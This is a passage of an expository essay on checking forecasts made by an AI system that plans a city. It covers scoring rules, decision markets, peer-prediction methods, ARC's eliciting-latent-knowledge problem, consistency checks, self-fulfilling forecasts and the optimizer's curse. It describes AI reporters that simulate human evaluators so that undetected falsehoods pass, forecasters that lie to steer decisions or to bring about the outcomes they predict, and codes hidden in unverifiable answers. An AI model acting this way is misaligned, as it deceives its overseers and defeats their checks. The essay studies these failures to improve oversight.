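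Sometimes the official can't use money at all. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), by Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, considers a giver with one prize and several people who want it. Each knows how much good he would do with it, and the giver can verify this at a cost. Under the best rule, the giver chooses a favourite and a threshold in advance. Suppose three planners compete for the city's contract, a check costs the equivalent of 10 points of value, and the official has made Ann the favourative with a threshold of 60. If the others claim plans worth 65 and 62, their claims are worth 55 and 52 after the cost of a check. Both are below 60, so Ann gets the contract without a check. If one of them claims 75, the official checks whichever of the three has made the highest claim after costs, and awards that planner the contract if the claim is true. No planner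 can gain by exaggerating, because Ann's rivals can't win without a check and her unchecked win doesn't depend on what she claims. The drawback is that Ann sometimes gets the contract when somebody else had a slightly better plan.

### Checking one aspect of a case

Glazer and Rubinstein ask how well a listener can judge a case if he can check only one aspect of it and cannot punish lies. The speaker wants a yes regardless of the facts, so he will say whatever is most likely to get it. Suppose a city plan has a housing score and a hospital score, each between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. An official should accept the plan if the scores add up to at least 1. The planner knows both scores, but the official has time to verify only one.

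If he ignores the planner, the best he can do is check housing and accept if it scores at least 0.5, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. He could instead ask the planner for both scores, check one at random, and accept if the planner told the truth about it. But a planner with a bad plan needs to lie about only one score, so the check misses the lie half the time. Since half of all plans are bad, he is again wrong a quarter of the time.

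The best rule is to let the planner choose which score to show, and to accept the plan if that score is at least 2/3. This reduces the error to one sixth. Two thirds of the remaining errors are bad plans that the official accepts, such as one that scores 0.7 for housing and 0.1 for hospitals. The rest are good plans that the official rejects, such as one that scores 0.6 for both.

No rule can do better, for a reason that Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Suppose the good plan is at (0.6, 0.6) and two bad ones are at (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). The bad planners can say anything the good planner can. If the official then checks housing, he can't tell the good plan from the first bad one, and if he checks hospitals, he can't tell it from the second. Either way, he rejects the good plan or accepts something that one of the bad planners could have shown him. The chances of error on the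 three plans must therefore add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein find enough non-overlapping triples of this kind to show that the total error must be at least one sixth.

Random checks work better for some other questions, such as whether the plan for the hospital with two generators is safe, which requires their repairs to fall in different months. If every combination of months is equally likely, one plan in 12 is unsafe, and learning only one of the months doesn't help the official tell whether the plan is safe. His best option is to ask for both months and flip a coin to decide which to verify. A planner with an unsafe plan has to lie about one of them, so the official catches him half the time and errs on one plan in 24. The best rule without a coin errs on 11 plans in 144, nearly twice as many. Random checking seems useful here because the official can catch a dangerous combination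 by verifying only half of it, though he has to know which pair to ask about.

With only two aspects, the official can always keep the error to one third or less, however likely the various plans are, but a city has far more than two. If a planner needs to lie about only one page in a million, 300 random checks will almost never find the lie, and in this model the official can't use a fine to make up for that.

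### Forecasts that decide which plan is adopted

Proper scoring can fail when the official uses the forecasts to choose between plans, because nobody sees the results of the plan he rejects. In Robin Hanson's original proposal for decision markets, traders forecast the results of each option, and the market cancels bets on the options that aren't chosen. Chen and colleagues show how this goes wrong, using the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her for how much she improves on the previous forecast, as measured by the quadratic score.

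If she is honest, the company will choose wind and she will earn nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind. If she claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, while reporting her true belief about solar, the company will choose solar. She expects to earn $2(2/3-1/3)^2 = 2/9$ for correcting the solar forecast, and nobody will score her lie about wind. The company ends up with the investment she considers worse.

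A single forecaster faces a similar temptation. Suppose he thinks that plan A has a 30% chance of failing and plan B a 99% chance. He expects a score of 0.58 if the official adopts A and 0.98 if the official adopts B, since a near-certain failure is much easier to forecast. So he reports a 100% chance of failure for A and his true estimate of 99% for B, and the official picks B because it seems less likely to fail.

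Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. If the official chooses option $b$ with probability $R(b)$, and $S_b$ is the forecaster's score for that option, the expected payment is

$$\sum_b R(b)\,\frac{E[S_b]}{R(b)} = \sum_b E[S_b],$$

which is what the forecaster would expect if the city could try every option. He can no longer gain by changing which one it picks. In the example, honesty about both plans now earns an expected 1.56 points, and the lie about A reduces this to 0.58. Chen and colleagues also prove that a market can't be strictly proper if any option has no chance of being chosen, because traders then have no reason to be accurate about it.

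The official must therefore sometimes adopt a plan that he knows is bad. If he gives the worse plan a 1% chance and it would leave 10,000 people without homes, keeping forecasts honest leaves 100 people without homes on average. He can make the chance as small as he likes, but he then has to divide the forecaster's score by it. At one in a million, the forecaster could owe the city about a million points, which may be more than he has. Forecasters also only need to believe that the official would carry out a disastrous plan if it were drawn, but they would probably be right to doubt it.

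This randomness has another benefit. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, warn that even honest conditional forecasts can mislead. If governments adopt a life-saving health programme only when many people are already dying, a market might predict more deaths with the programme than without it. If governments adopt the programme at random, that connection disappears.

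The city could avoid the danger by asking for predicted verdicts instead of predicted results, because checkers can read pages from both plans without anyone adopting either. Or it could ask one expert to recommend a plan instead of forecasting every option. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company offer its expert a share of the profit, so that he wants the same thing as the company. The city might pay its expert according to how many residents are well off in year ten, and could then always follow his advice. But this works with only one expert, and he doesn't have to give an honest forecast of the plans he didn't recommend.

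### Forecasts that never resolve

Some questions will never be answered, or will be answered too late to score the forecasters. For example, the city can't observe what would have happened under a plan it rejected, and most of its forecasters may be dead before anyone sees how the plan it adopted affects their grandchildren. Forecasts on these questions can only be compared with other people's forecasts.

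The simplest approach, paying people when their answers match, discourages them from using private knowledge. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises a picture of an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for labelling it "lynx", because others are unlikely to know the species. More sophisticated rules try to solve this.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for his own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, with a score of roughly

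$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share giving the answer}}{\text{predicted share}},$$

and adds a second score for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of forecasters think that the plan will make the courts less fair, but on average they predicted that only 15% would. Those 30% score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the others score about −0.19. The idea is that someone who holds a view should treat it as evidence that others hold it too, and so should expect it to be more common than people in general predict. This assumes that everyone started with the same prior beliefs and that the others are answering honestly. The original version also needs a large group.

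Lehmann finds surprisingly little evidence about whether the serum itself works. Most studies told people that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining the rule. Telling people this is effective. In one experiment, people who had to donate gave 44% of their earnings. People answering a hypothetical question said they would give 77%, but those who were also told that honesty paid said 47%. But such studies test whether people believe the promise, which may be false, because under many of these rules a group can earn at least as much by agreeing on a dishonest answer.

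Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had forecasters predict other forecasters' forecasts. The full version pays each of two groups according to how close its median forecast is to the other group's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

In their first study, which had 1,284 participants, people randomly assigned to this method were about as accurate as people paid on real outcomes under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Lehmann cautions that the people assigned to this method were trying to match a team of superforecasters, whom the organisers had scored against real outcomes, so the study doesn't show what happens when two groups have only each other to match. In a second study, two experienced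 teams gave fairly similar estimates of how various policies affected COVID-19 deaths, but nobody can check whether the estimates were right.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that settles itself. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small probability. It pays each forecaster for how much he improved on the one before him, treating the final forecast as if it were the truth:

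$$\sum_i r_i \ln\frac{q_i}{q_i'},$$

where $q_i'$ is the previous forecaster's probability for result $i$, $q_i$ is his own, and $r_i$ is the final one. If he raises a resident's risk from 3% to 10% and the market ends at 12%, he gains 0.079. If it ends back at 3%, he loses 0.037. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for others to dilute their influence on the final number. If everyone just repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on anything and nobody earns anything.

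Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, share the same prior beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent of one another once the truth is fixed. If enough independent evidence arrives later, the final forecast becomes a good substitute for the truth. They still call for experiments to test how well the market works in practice.

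None of these methods removes an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose they all rely on the housing register, which leaves out people who sleep in stairwells, so they estimate that 1% of residents will be homeless when the true figure is 3%. Under the truth serum, they can all give the same wrong answer and correctly predict that the others will too. Two groups scored against each other will agree. In the self-settling market, a forecaster who has seen the stairwells and raises the estimate to 3% will lose money if later forecasters go back to the register. Twenty copies of one AI system could easily share such an error, because they have the same training and their evidence is far from independent.

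The city has some real checks, and it might hope to supplement them by scoring the unread pages against other forecasts. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds that this can backfire. In the setting it studies, checking a few random reports takes less access to the truth than combining those checks with payments for agreement. Such payments give people a reason to coordinate on a false answer, and extra checks are needed to make honesty more profitable than coordinating. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false answers, and gave less truthful reports than workers on a flat fee, though honesty took them no effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a way to compare such schemes. A score of 1 means a scheme works as well as checking every answer, and 0 means it works no better than paying people at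 random.

### Forecasters who don't want the payment

All of these rules work only if the forecaster cares about the payment. Lehmann describes a manager who asks how likely his firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm couldn't pay, so the forecaster would be paid only if the firm survived, and does best by reporting a risk of zero. The city of Birch would get the same answer about its dam if a flood would wipe out the city's treasury. It could keep the money in a bank somewhere else, but that wouldn't help with forecasts of a global catastrophe, because nobody would care about the prize afterwards.

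The forecaster may also care about something more than the payment. A planner who has spent ten years on his plan might give up his fee to see it adopted. It is hard to say what would count as a payment to an AI system. Money gives the company that runs the system a reason to want accurate forecasts, but it gives the system itself a reason only if the system cares about the company's income. Developers can use a proper scoring rule in training, which should make accurate forecasts more likely in situations like those the system was trained on. But this doesn't guarantee that the system will be trying to score well when it forecasts the lives of a million residents. If it isn't, even a fine of 3,300 times the gain may not deter it at all.

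## Checking a forecaster who knows more than the checker

An AI's forecast that the housing register will list a resident as housed can come true even if she is sleeping in a stairwell. For example, a housing officer might falsify her entry to meet a target. A checker who saw only the register couldn't tell that the entry was false, but the AI probably had to work out that the officer would falsify it to predict the entry correctly.

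Christiano and colleagues at ARC use the name "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of getting an AI to report such facts. The knowledge is latent because the AI uses it in its calculations but doesn't include it in its output. In their example of the guarded diamond, the owner could install more cameras, each watching the others. The researchers think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system.

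### Two kinds of reporter

The starting point is to attach a second component, a reporter, to the model that makes the predictions. The reporter has access to the model's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and the reporter is trained until its answers match theirs. The hope is that it will then answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

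Two very different reporters could come out of this training. A direct translator takes what the model has worked out and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, and reports that. In the city, they would answer as follows:

| What happens to the resident | What the evidence shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
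| She lives in her flat | A genuine register entry | Housed | Housed |
| She sleeps in a stairwell | A clumsy forgery | Homeless | Homeless |
| She sleeps in a stairwell | A forgery that no checker could detect | Homeless | Housed |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and people can't use cases like that for training because they would label them wrongly.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If forgeries fool caseworkers in five of the 1,000 cases they label, a direct translator that knows the truth matches 995 labels, but a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this part of the problem. Possible remedies include penalising only those answers that people are confident are wrong, or having an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken.

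But even if every label is correct, the two reporters score equally well, so which one the training finds will depend on something else. That might be simplicity, and the simpler reporter isn't necessarily the honest one. If the model represents the world as a vast number of particles, the translator needs a rule for recognising a home among them, while the simulator needs only the rough rules that people use to reason about homes.

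Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get more informative labels. In one, a person tampers with the camera to fool other people, then labels the case himself. This would penalise a reporter that copies the people who were fooled, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, because that reporter would detect every trick a human could devise. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody has discovered.

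AI assistants could also teach people new science to help them label harder cases. But even if methods such as debate made these assistants completely honest, the model might learn things through training much more efficiently than the assistants could explain them. Another approach is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict best, but that picture might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond.

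These objections show only that the methods could fail. ARC rejects a method as soon as someone describes one plausible case in which it fails, because it wants methods that will still work for much more capable systems. A method that fails this test might still work well for the AI that planned the city, but the official could not tell from the clean sample whether it had. If the checkers rely on a human simulator, they will miss every undetectable forgery, however many pages they read.

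### The prize round of 2022

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 submissions, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A winning proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples listed up to that point, but it didn't have to solve the problem.

One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a robber might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. He makes ten attempts, each faster than the last, and only on the tenth does the screen go up too quickly for the camera to catch. A human simulator reports that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, while a direct translator gives nearly the same answer on the ninth and tenth. But the test for an abrupt change depends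 on how the model stores its knowledge. If it stores sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the model's internal state even though the sentence now describes a very different world, so an honest reporter may look more erratic than a dishonest one.

Another group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, since honest answers should carry a lot of useful information. A dishonest reporter could get the same reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

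The organisers were impressed by the quality of the submissions, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered. This might be because those approaches were the natural ones to try, or just because the entrants had all read the same report.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of ARC's worry. They model the AI's decisions and the evaluator's feedback with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. They also distinguish truthfulness, giving the correct answer, from honesty, giving the answer the AI considers most probable. The two coincide when a capable enough AI has enough information to work out the answer.

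One theorem shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible in training will say what the evaluator would say. Another applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs may then produce one that simulates the evaluator, and its behaviour during training would not reveal this.

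The second result describes only what may happen, without giving a probability. It also doesn't apply to a method with some basis for favouring the honest AI, such as examining the AI's internal calculations. But Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the difficulty about the missing diamond. Even this easier version has no guaranteed solution that relies on behaviour alone.

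Their definition of honesty would also work poorly for the city. If 40,000 residents each have a 3% risk of being badly off, an AI that gives the most probable answer will say that each of them will be fine. All 40,000 answers would count as honest under this definition, but about 1,200 would be false, so the official should ask for probabilities instead.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model on a range of evaluators, from poor to good, so that people can later ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. It cites earlier work that found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true, which suggests that the models often contain the relevant knowledge. But no ideal evaluator exists to supply labels, so the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it was trained on, and the second theorem covers this kind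 of extrapolation.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to train an honest persona that reveals what a model knows. Another model writes the training examples. It is given two sets of hidden instructions, one designed to produce a biased answer and one not, along with the answer each produced. A reviewer who saw only the answers wouldn't know which instructions produced which, so the honest persona can't do well merely by imitating such a reviewer. The idea is close to ARC's example of the person who tampers with the camera and then labels the case, so it has the same weakness in the worst case. It may still help a lot with the kinds of concealment included in the training.

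### A chain of people who each judge one day

Honest answers to factual questions would still not tell the official whether the whole future was good. He might not know what to ask, or might not understand what makes a distant future good. Christiano and colleagues suggest building up a judgement of the whole from questions about a single day, using an AI that answers such questions honestly:

1. A person compares possible versions of himself 24 hours from now, and chooses the one he would most trust to make the next choice. If one of them has eaten and another has missed a meal, he will probably prefer the first. He may also choose somebody else, for example if he is about to die.
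2. The AI predicts whom that delegate would choose in turn, from the same set of possible futures.
3. It repeats the prediction many times, producing a long chain of delegates who have had more and more time to learn and think.
4. It chooses today's action according to how much the last delegate would approve of it.

The AI couldn't predict a distant delegate's opinions in any detail. Christiano and colleagues hope it wouldn't need to, because almost any delegate would want people to have stayed safe and kept their options and resources.

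Christiano and colleagues also assume that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf. They assume that people will be content with a future in which AI systems mostly look after the basics and wait for people to decide what they want, and that both the AI and the people can reason sensibly about the arrangement. They offer the proposal mainly to show that plain factual answers might be enough to guide a powerful AI, and don't claim that it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

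The chain differs from a random sample in what it does with errors. If the checkers wrongly pass one resident's page, they have misjudged one resident. If a delegate hands over to someone with bad judgement, every later choice may be wrong. Ten years contain about 3,650 daily handovers. If each has a 0.1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain survives is

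$$0.999^{3650} \approx 2.6\%.$$

Keeping the risk of failure below 5% would require an error rate of about one in 71,000 per handover. Random checks can't establish a rate that low. If 300 randomly chosen handovers all proved sound, as many as 34 of the others could still be bad, at 95% confidence, and one might be enough to ruin the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this risk, because each day's decisions affect who will make the next day's.

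The chain has an advantage when the value of the whole isn't the sum of its parts. The last delegate can consider the city's courts, its elections and how similar its residents' lives are together, and he may understand them much better than anyone alive today. With a random sample, present checkers judge each part by their own standards.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about manipulation that nobody along the chain would notice. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advert for somebody to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. Each day's version of him seems fine to the previous day's. Honest answers to factual questions may not reveal the problem, because he doesn't understand how the advert works.

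Suppose an advert could make a man want a world devoted to paperclips. The suggestion is to compare that version of him with the versions who watched other adverts. He has no reason today to prefer one advert to another, and nearly all of those other versions think that a world devoted to paperclips would be bad. The AI can therefore treat the enthusiast as an exception without knowing how the advert worked. This relies on successful manipulation being rare unless somebody is aiming for it.

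They also point out where averaging goes wrong. Suppose people stay sane only in ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad. Most of the possible versions would then be mad, and the average would mostly reflect their judgments. The AI would need a further presumption in favour of the conditions people are used to. That could be hard to apply to a ten-year plan meant to change the conditions in which a million people live. Christiano and colleagues call the approach their best guess, and say it needs much more work before anyone can tell whether it is viable.

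### Contradictions between forecasts

A checker who knows less than the AI can still catch it in a contradiction. Suppose that on one page the AI gives the new dialysis clinic a 70% chance of opening by the end of year four, and on another page a 60% chance of opening by the end of year six. A clinic that has opened by year four has also opened by year six, so the second probability can't be lower than the first.

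The size of the contradiction can be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting at the AI's odds. He would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the clinic opens by year six, and sell for 70p a ticket worth £1 if it opens by year four. If the clinic opens by year four, the payouts cancel out and he keeps the 10p difference. He also keeps 10p if it hasn't opened by year six, because both tickets are worthless. If it opens in year five or six, he collects £1 as well.

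Economists call this arbitrage, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used it to measure how inconsistent language models are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the largest profit that a trader could guarantee from a whole set of forecasts for each £1 staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, $b_i$ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise. For the clinic, the guaranteed profit is 5p, with half of the stake on each ticket. This matches the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, which is to move each of them by five points, to 65%. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the guaranteed profit is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all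 the forecasts.

The official could draw 300 residents at random and ask the AI a set of related questions about each, in separate sessions so that it can't copy its earlier answers. If no set contained a contradiction, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of contradictory sets, with 95% confidence. Some checks can cover the whole city. The expected number of badly off residents must equal the sum of every resident's probability of being badly off, which a computer can add up in a moment. If the probabilities on the million pages add up to 20,000 and the AI gives 12,000 as the expected total, it has made a mistake somewhere.

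Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for systems whose answers people can't judge. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating the board makes no difference to the game in a position without pawns or castling, but it sometimes greatly changed the program's estimate of who was winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the estimate changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions. A search designed to find such failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so the official may want to search for contradictions as well as check a random sample.

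They also put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked both whether something would happen and whether it would not, GPT-3.5-turbo gave strongly inconsistent answers for 53% of questions and GPT-4 for 11%. Both models strongly violated Bayes' rule, which requires that $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$, more often (69% and 59%). Instructing GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced the first kind of violation to 3%, but slightly increased its inconsistency between different wordings of the same question.

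Later models have also been inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, often failed the tests. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast, which reduced its arbitrage violations by 15% overall but made its forecasts on opposite questions less consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on next-day stock returns. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2p per £1 staked for the most consistent model to about 20p for the least. Irrelevant details in the question could increase this profit tenfold. Adding related questions to a set never lowers the measured inconsistency, so a model that looks consistent on a few questions may be inconsistent on many.

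Consistency is more useful to the official because it also indicates accuracy to some extent. In this study, the more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But this is a comparison between models, and doesn't show that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways to remove contradictions from the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1. They measured accuracy by the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better). Changing the forecasts just enough to make them consistent removed every contradiction tested but improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to repair them also removed every contradiction but made the score 4.0% worse. The best method was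 to train a model to read the reasons behind all the related forecasts before revising them. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, without showing which, but forecasts can be consistent and still all be wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. A human simulator could be just as consistent if it always reported what one careful, well-informed person would believe. Once developers train forecasters to pass consistency tests, passing will probably be weaker evidence that a forecaster understands the world well.

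### Worlds where every forecast resolves

A checker can score forecasts about a simulated world without waiting ten years for the outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The computer then plays on and resolves every question. It can also go back to turn 60, give a civilisation 500 pieces of gold or a new government, and play the changed game, so it can score forecasts about a choice that the original game didn't include.

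Nine models, none of them among today's strongest, could read the reports almost perfectly but had trouble predicting the distant future. On yes-or-no questions, their average Brier score was 0.205 for 30 turns ahead, 0.287 for 150 turns and 0.264 for 210 turns. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the models did worse than that on average at 150 and 210 turns.

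Another result is more worrying for anyone who uses forecasts to look for bad parts. Lee and colleagues asked for a level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In a related analysis, about half of the results at the longest distances fell below that level. If the AI made the same kind of error about household savings in year ten, it would describe a degree of poverty as very unlikely when it would affect half the city.

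A simulated city could also test the checking procedure. Someone could run many plans, have the checkers read 300 forecasts from each, and see how often a clean sample came from a city that went badly. The simulation could include falsified registers. Its operators would still know who was really housed, so they could train a reporter on cases that would fool a caseworker.

The difficulty is moving from the simulation to a real city. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer opponents don't adapt as people do. The models' rankings in the game correlated at only 0.43 with their rankings on part of a benchmark of real questions. The second theorem of Friedl and colleagues also applies even to a simulation with flawless labels, because a reporter could be honest wherever the operators can see everything and still simulate the evaluator elsewhere.

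### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts don't affect the simulated game, but people in the city will read them and act on them. Suppose parents at a struggling school look up its chance of closing. If the published figure is below 50%, most of them keep their children there, and the real chance is 20%. If it is 50% or more, they move their children elsewhere, and the real chance is 95%. The AI would then be accurate whether it published 20% or 95%. Fluri and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points, and note that their consistency checks can't handle cases with more than one.

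A proper scoring rule can make the AI prefer the wrong forecast. Under the quadratic score, it expects 0.68 points for publishing 20% and 0.905 for publishing 95%, because a nearly certain closure is easier to predict. If it is trying to maximise its score, it will publish 95% and help cause the closure. Anyone who later compares the forecast with the result will conclude that the AI foresaw the closure.

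Sometimes no forecast can be right. Suppose the city will build a flood barrier if the AI puts the risk of a flood at 10% or more. The risk is 40% without the barrier and 1% with it. If the AI publishes 40%, the city builds the barrier and the risk falls to 1%. If it publishes 1%, the city builds nothing and the risk stays at 40%.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle to remove the temptation to influence events. The AI writes its forecast, and a random device then decides whether anyone may read it. Usually people read it, and the AI receives no score. Occasionally the device seals the forecast until the result is known, and the AI receives a score. If $E$ is the event that the forecast is sealed and $S$ is a proper score, the AI's expected reward is

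$$P(E)\times \mathbb{E}[S \mid E].$$

A sealed forecast can't affect the result, so the AI does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the forecast. For the school, it will say 20%, assuming that parents stay when they have no forecast. For the flood, it will say 40%, and the official can use that figure to decide whether to build the barrier. If the barrier is built, the figure will no longer be accurate, but it will have helped the official decide.

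This works well for warnings but is less suited to approving the plan, because the official wants to know what will happen in a city that has read the forecasts and acted on them. In the sealed cases, the city would also have to adopt the plan without reading the forecast, or the AI would be forecasting a city without the plan. If the city sealed 1% of forecasts, it would need 100 forecasts, on average, for each one it could score, and would wait ten years for the result.

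The AI must also optimize only its score for the current forecast. If it optimizes later scores too, it could use the forecasts that people do read to make future events easier to predict. Sealing a forecast also doesn't help if the city scores it against a falsified register.

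## What changes when an optimiser chose the outcome

Suppose the city's AI wrote 1,000 plans, scored them all, and showed the official only the winner. The winner may have a high score because it is good. It may also have won because its forecasts were too optimistic, it sacrificed something the score left out, it favoured the residents the checkers were going to sample, or it caused harms that checkers don't notice. Drawing a new random sample after the AI has committed to one plan removes any advantage from knowing the sample and some of the advantage from lucky scores. It does little about values missing from the score, and nothing about harms the checkers can't recognise.

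### The best of a thousand plans

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* quotes, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the person who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

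The city's plans differ in quality, so picking the one with the best score helps. Write a plan's score as $s = v + e$, where $v$ is its true value compared with an average plan and $e$ is the error. Suppose both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so about half of the winning score is error, and the plan's true value is about 2.3. The official should still prefer it to a plan picked at random, but he shouldn't believe its score. If the AI searches 10,000 plans instead, the winning score rises to about 5.4 and the true value to about 2.7.

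The usual correction is to shrink every score towards the average:

$$E[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. This can change which plan wins. A plan that scores 4 with an error of the usual size shrinks to 2. A plan that scores only 3, but whose error has half the usual standard deviation, shrinks to 2.4, and is the better choice. Smith and Winkler handle this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of a group and adjusts each estimate accordingly. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, so did a paper that the post's author and his colleagues published a year later.

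Disappointment also shrinks when some options really are much better than others, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures for this effect in 2007, but the effect remained.

How much a fresh sample helps depends on where the errors came from. Suppose the checkers scored 300 pages from each plan, the standard error from sampling was 1.15 points, and the plans' true averages vary around 67 with the same standard deviation. The winner's first sample will average about 72.3, although its true average is about 69.6. A second sample of 300 pages from the winner will be right on average, because it is drawn independently of the sample that picked the plan. But if the winner scored well because the AI underestimated how long its tramline would take to build, the new pages will contain the same mistake, and reading more of them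 won't remove it. New checkers would remove errors peculiar to the first ones, but not this one.

### Values that nobody scored

An optimiser can also do harm when the scores are perfectly accurate but leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of those attributes.

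Suppose the city's ten services share £100 million a year, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of its budget in millions of pounds, so each extra pound a service gets adds less value than the one before. The AI's score covers every service except the courts. At the start, the courts get £19 million and the other services get £9 million each. The AI then moves money from the courts to the other nine in equal shares.

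| Courts' budget | Each other service | Change in the score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £19 million | £9.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| £10 million | £10.0 million | +0.95 | +0.31 |
| £4.2 million | £10.6 million | +1.51 | 0 |
| £1 million | £11.0 million | +1.81 | −1.14 |
| £10,000 | £11.1 million | +1.90 | −5.65 |

At first the AI improves the city, because the courts had more than their share. After that, the score keeps rising while the city gets worse. Someone who judged the AI by its first few changes would conclude that the score was a good guide.

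Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that something like this happens very generally. Write $U(s)$ for the person's utility in state $s$ and $C(s)\le 0$ for the limit on resources, and assume that every attribute adds to utility and uses up resources. If the robot's changes settle down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem says when it isn't. Optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any level you name, provided that two conditions hold:

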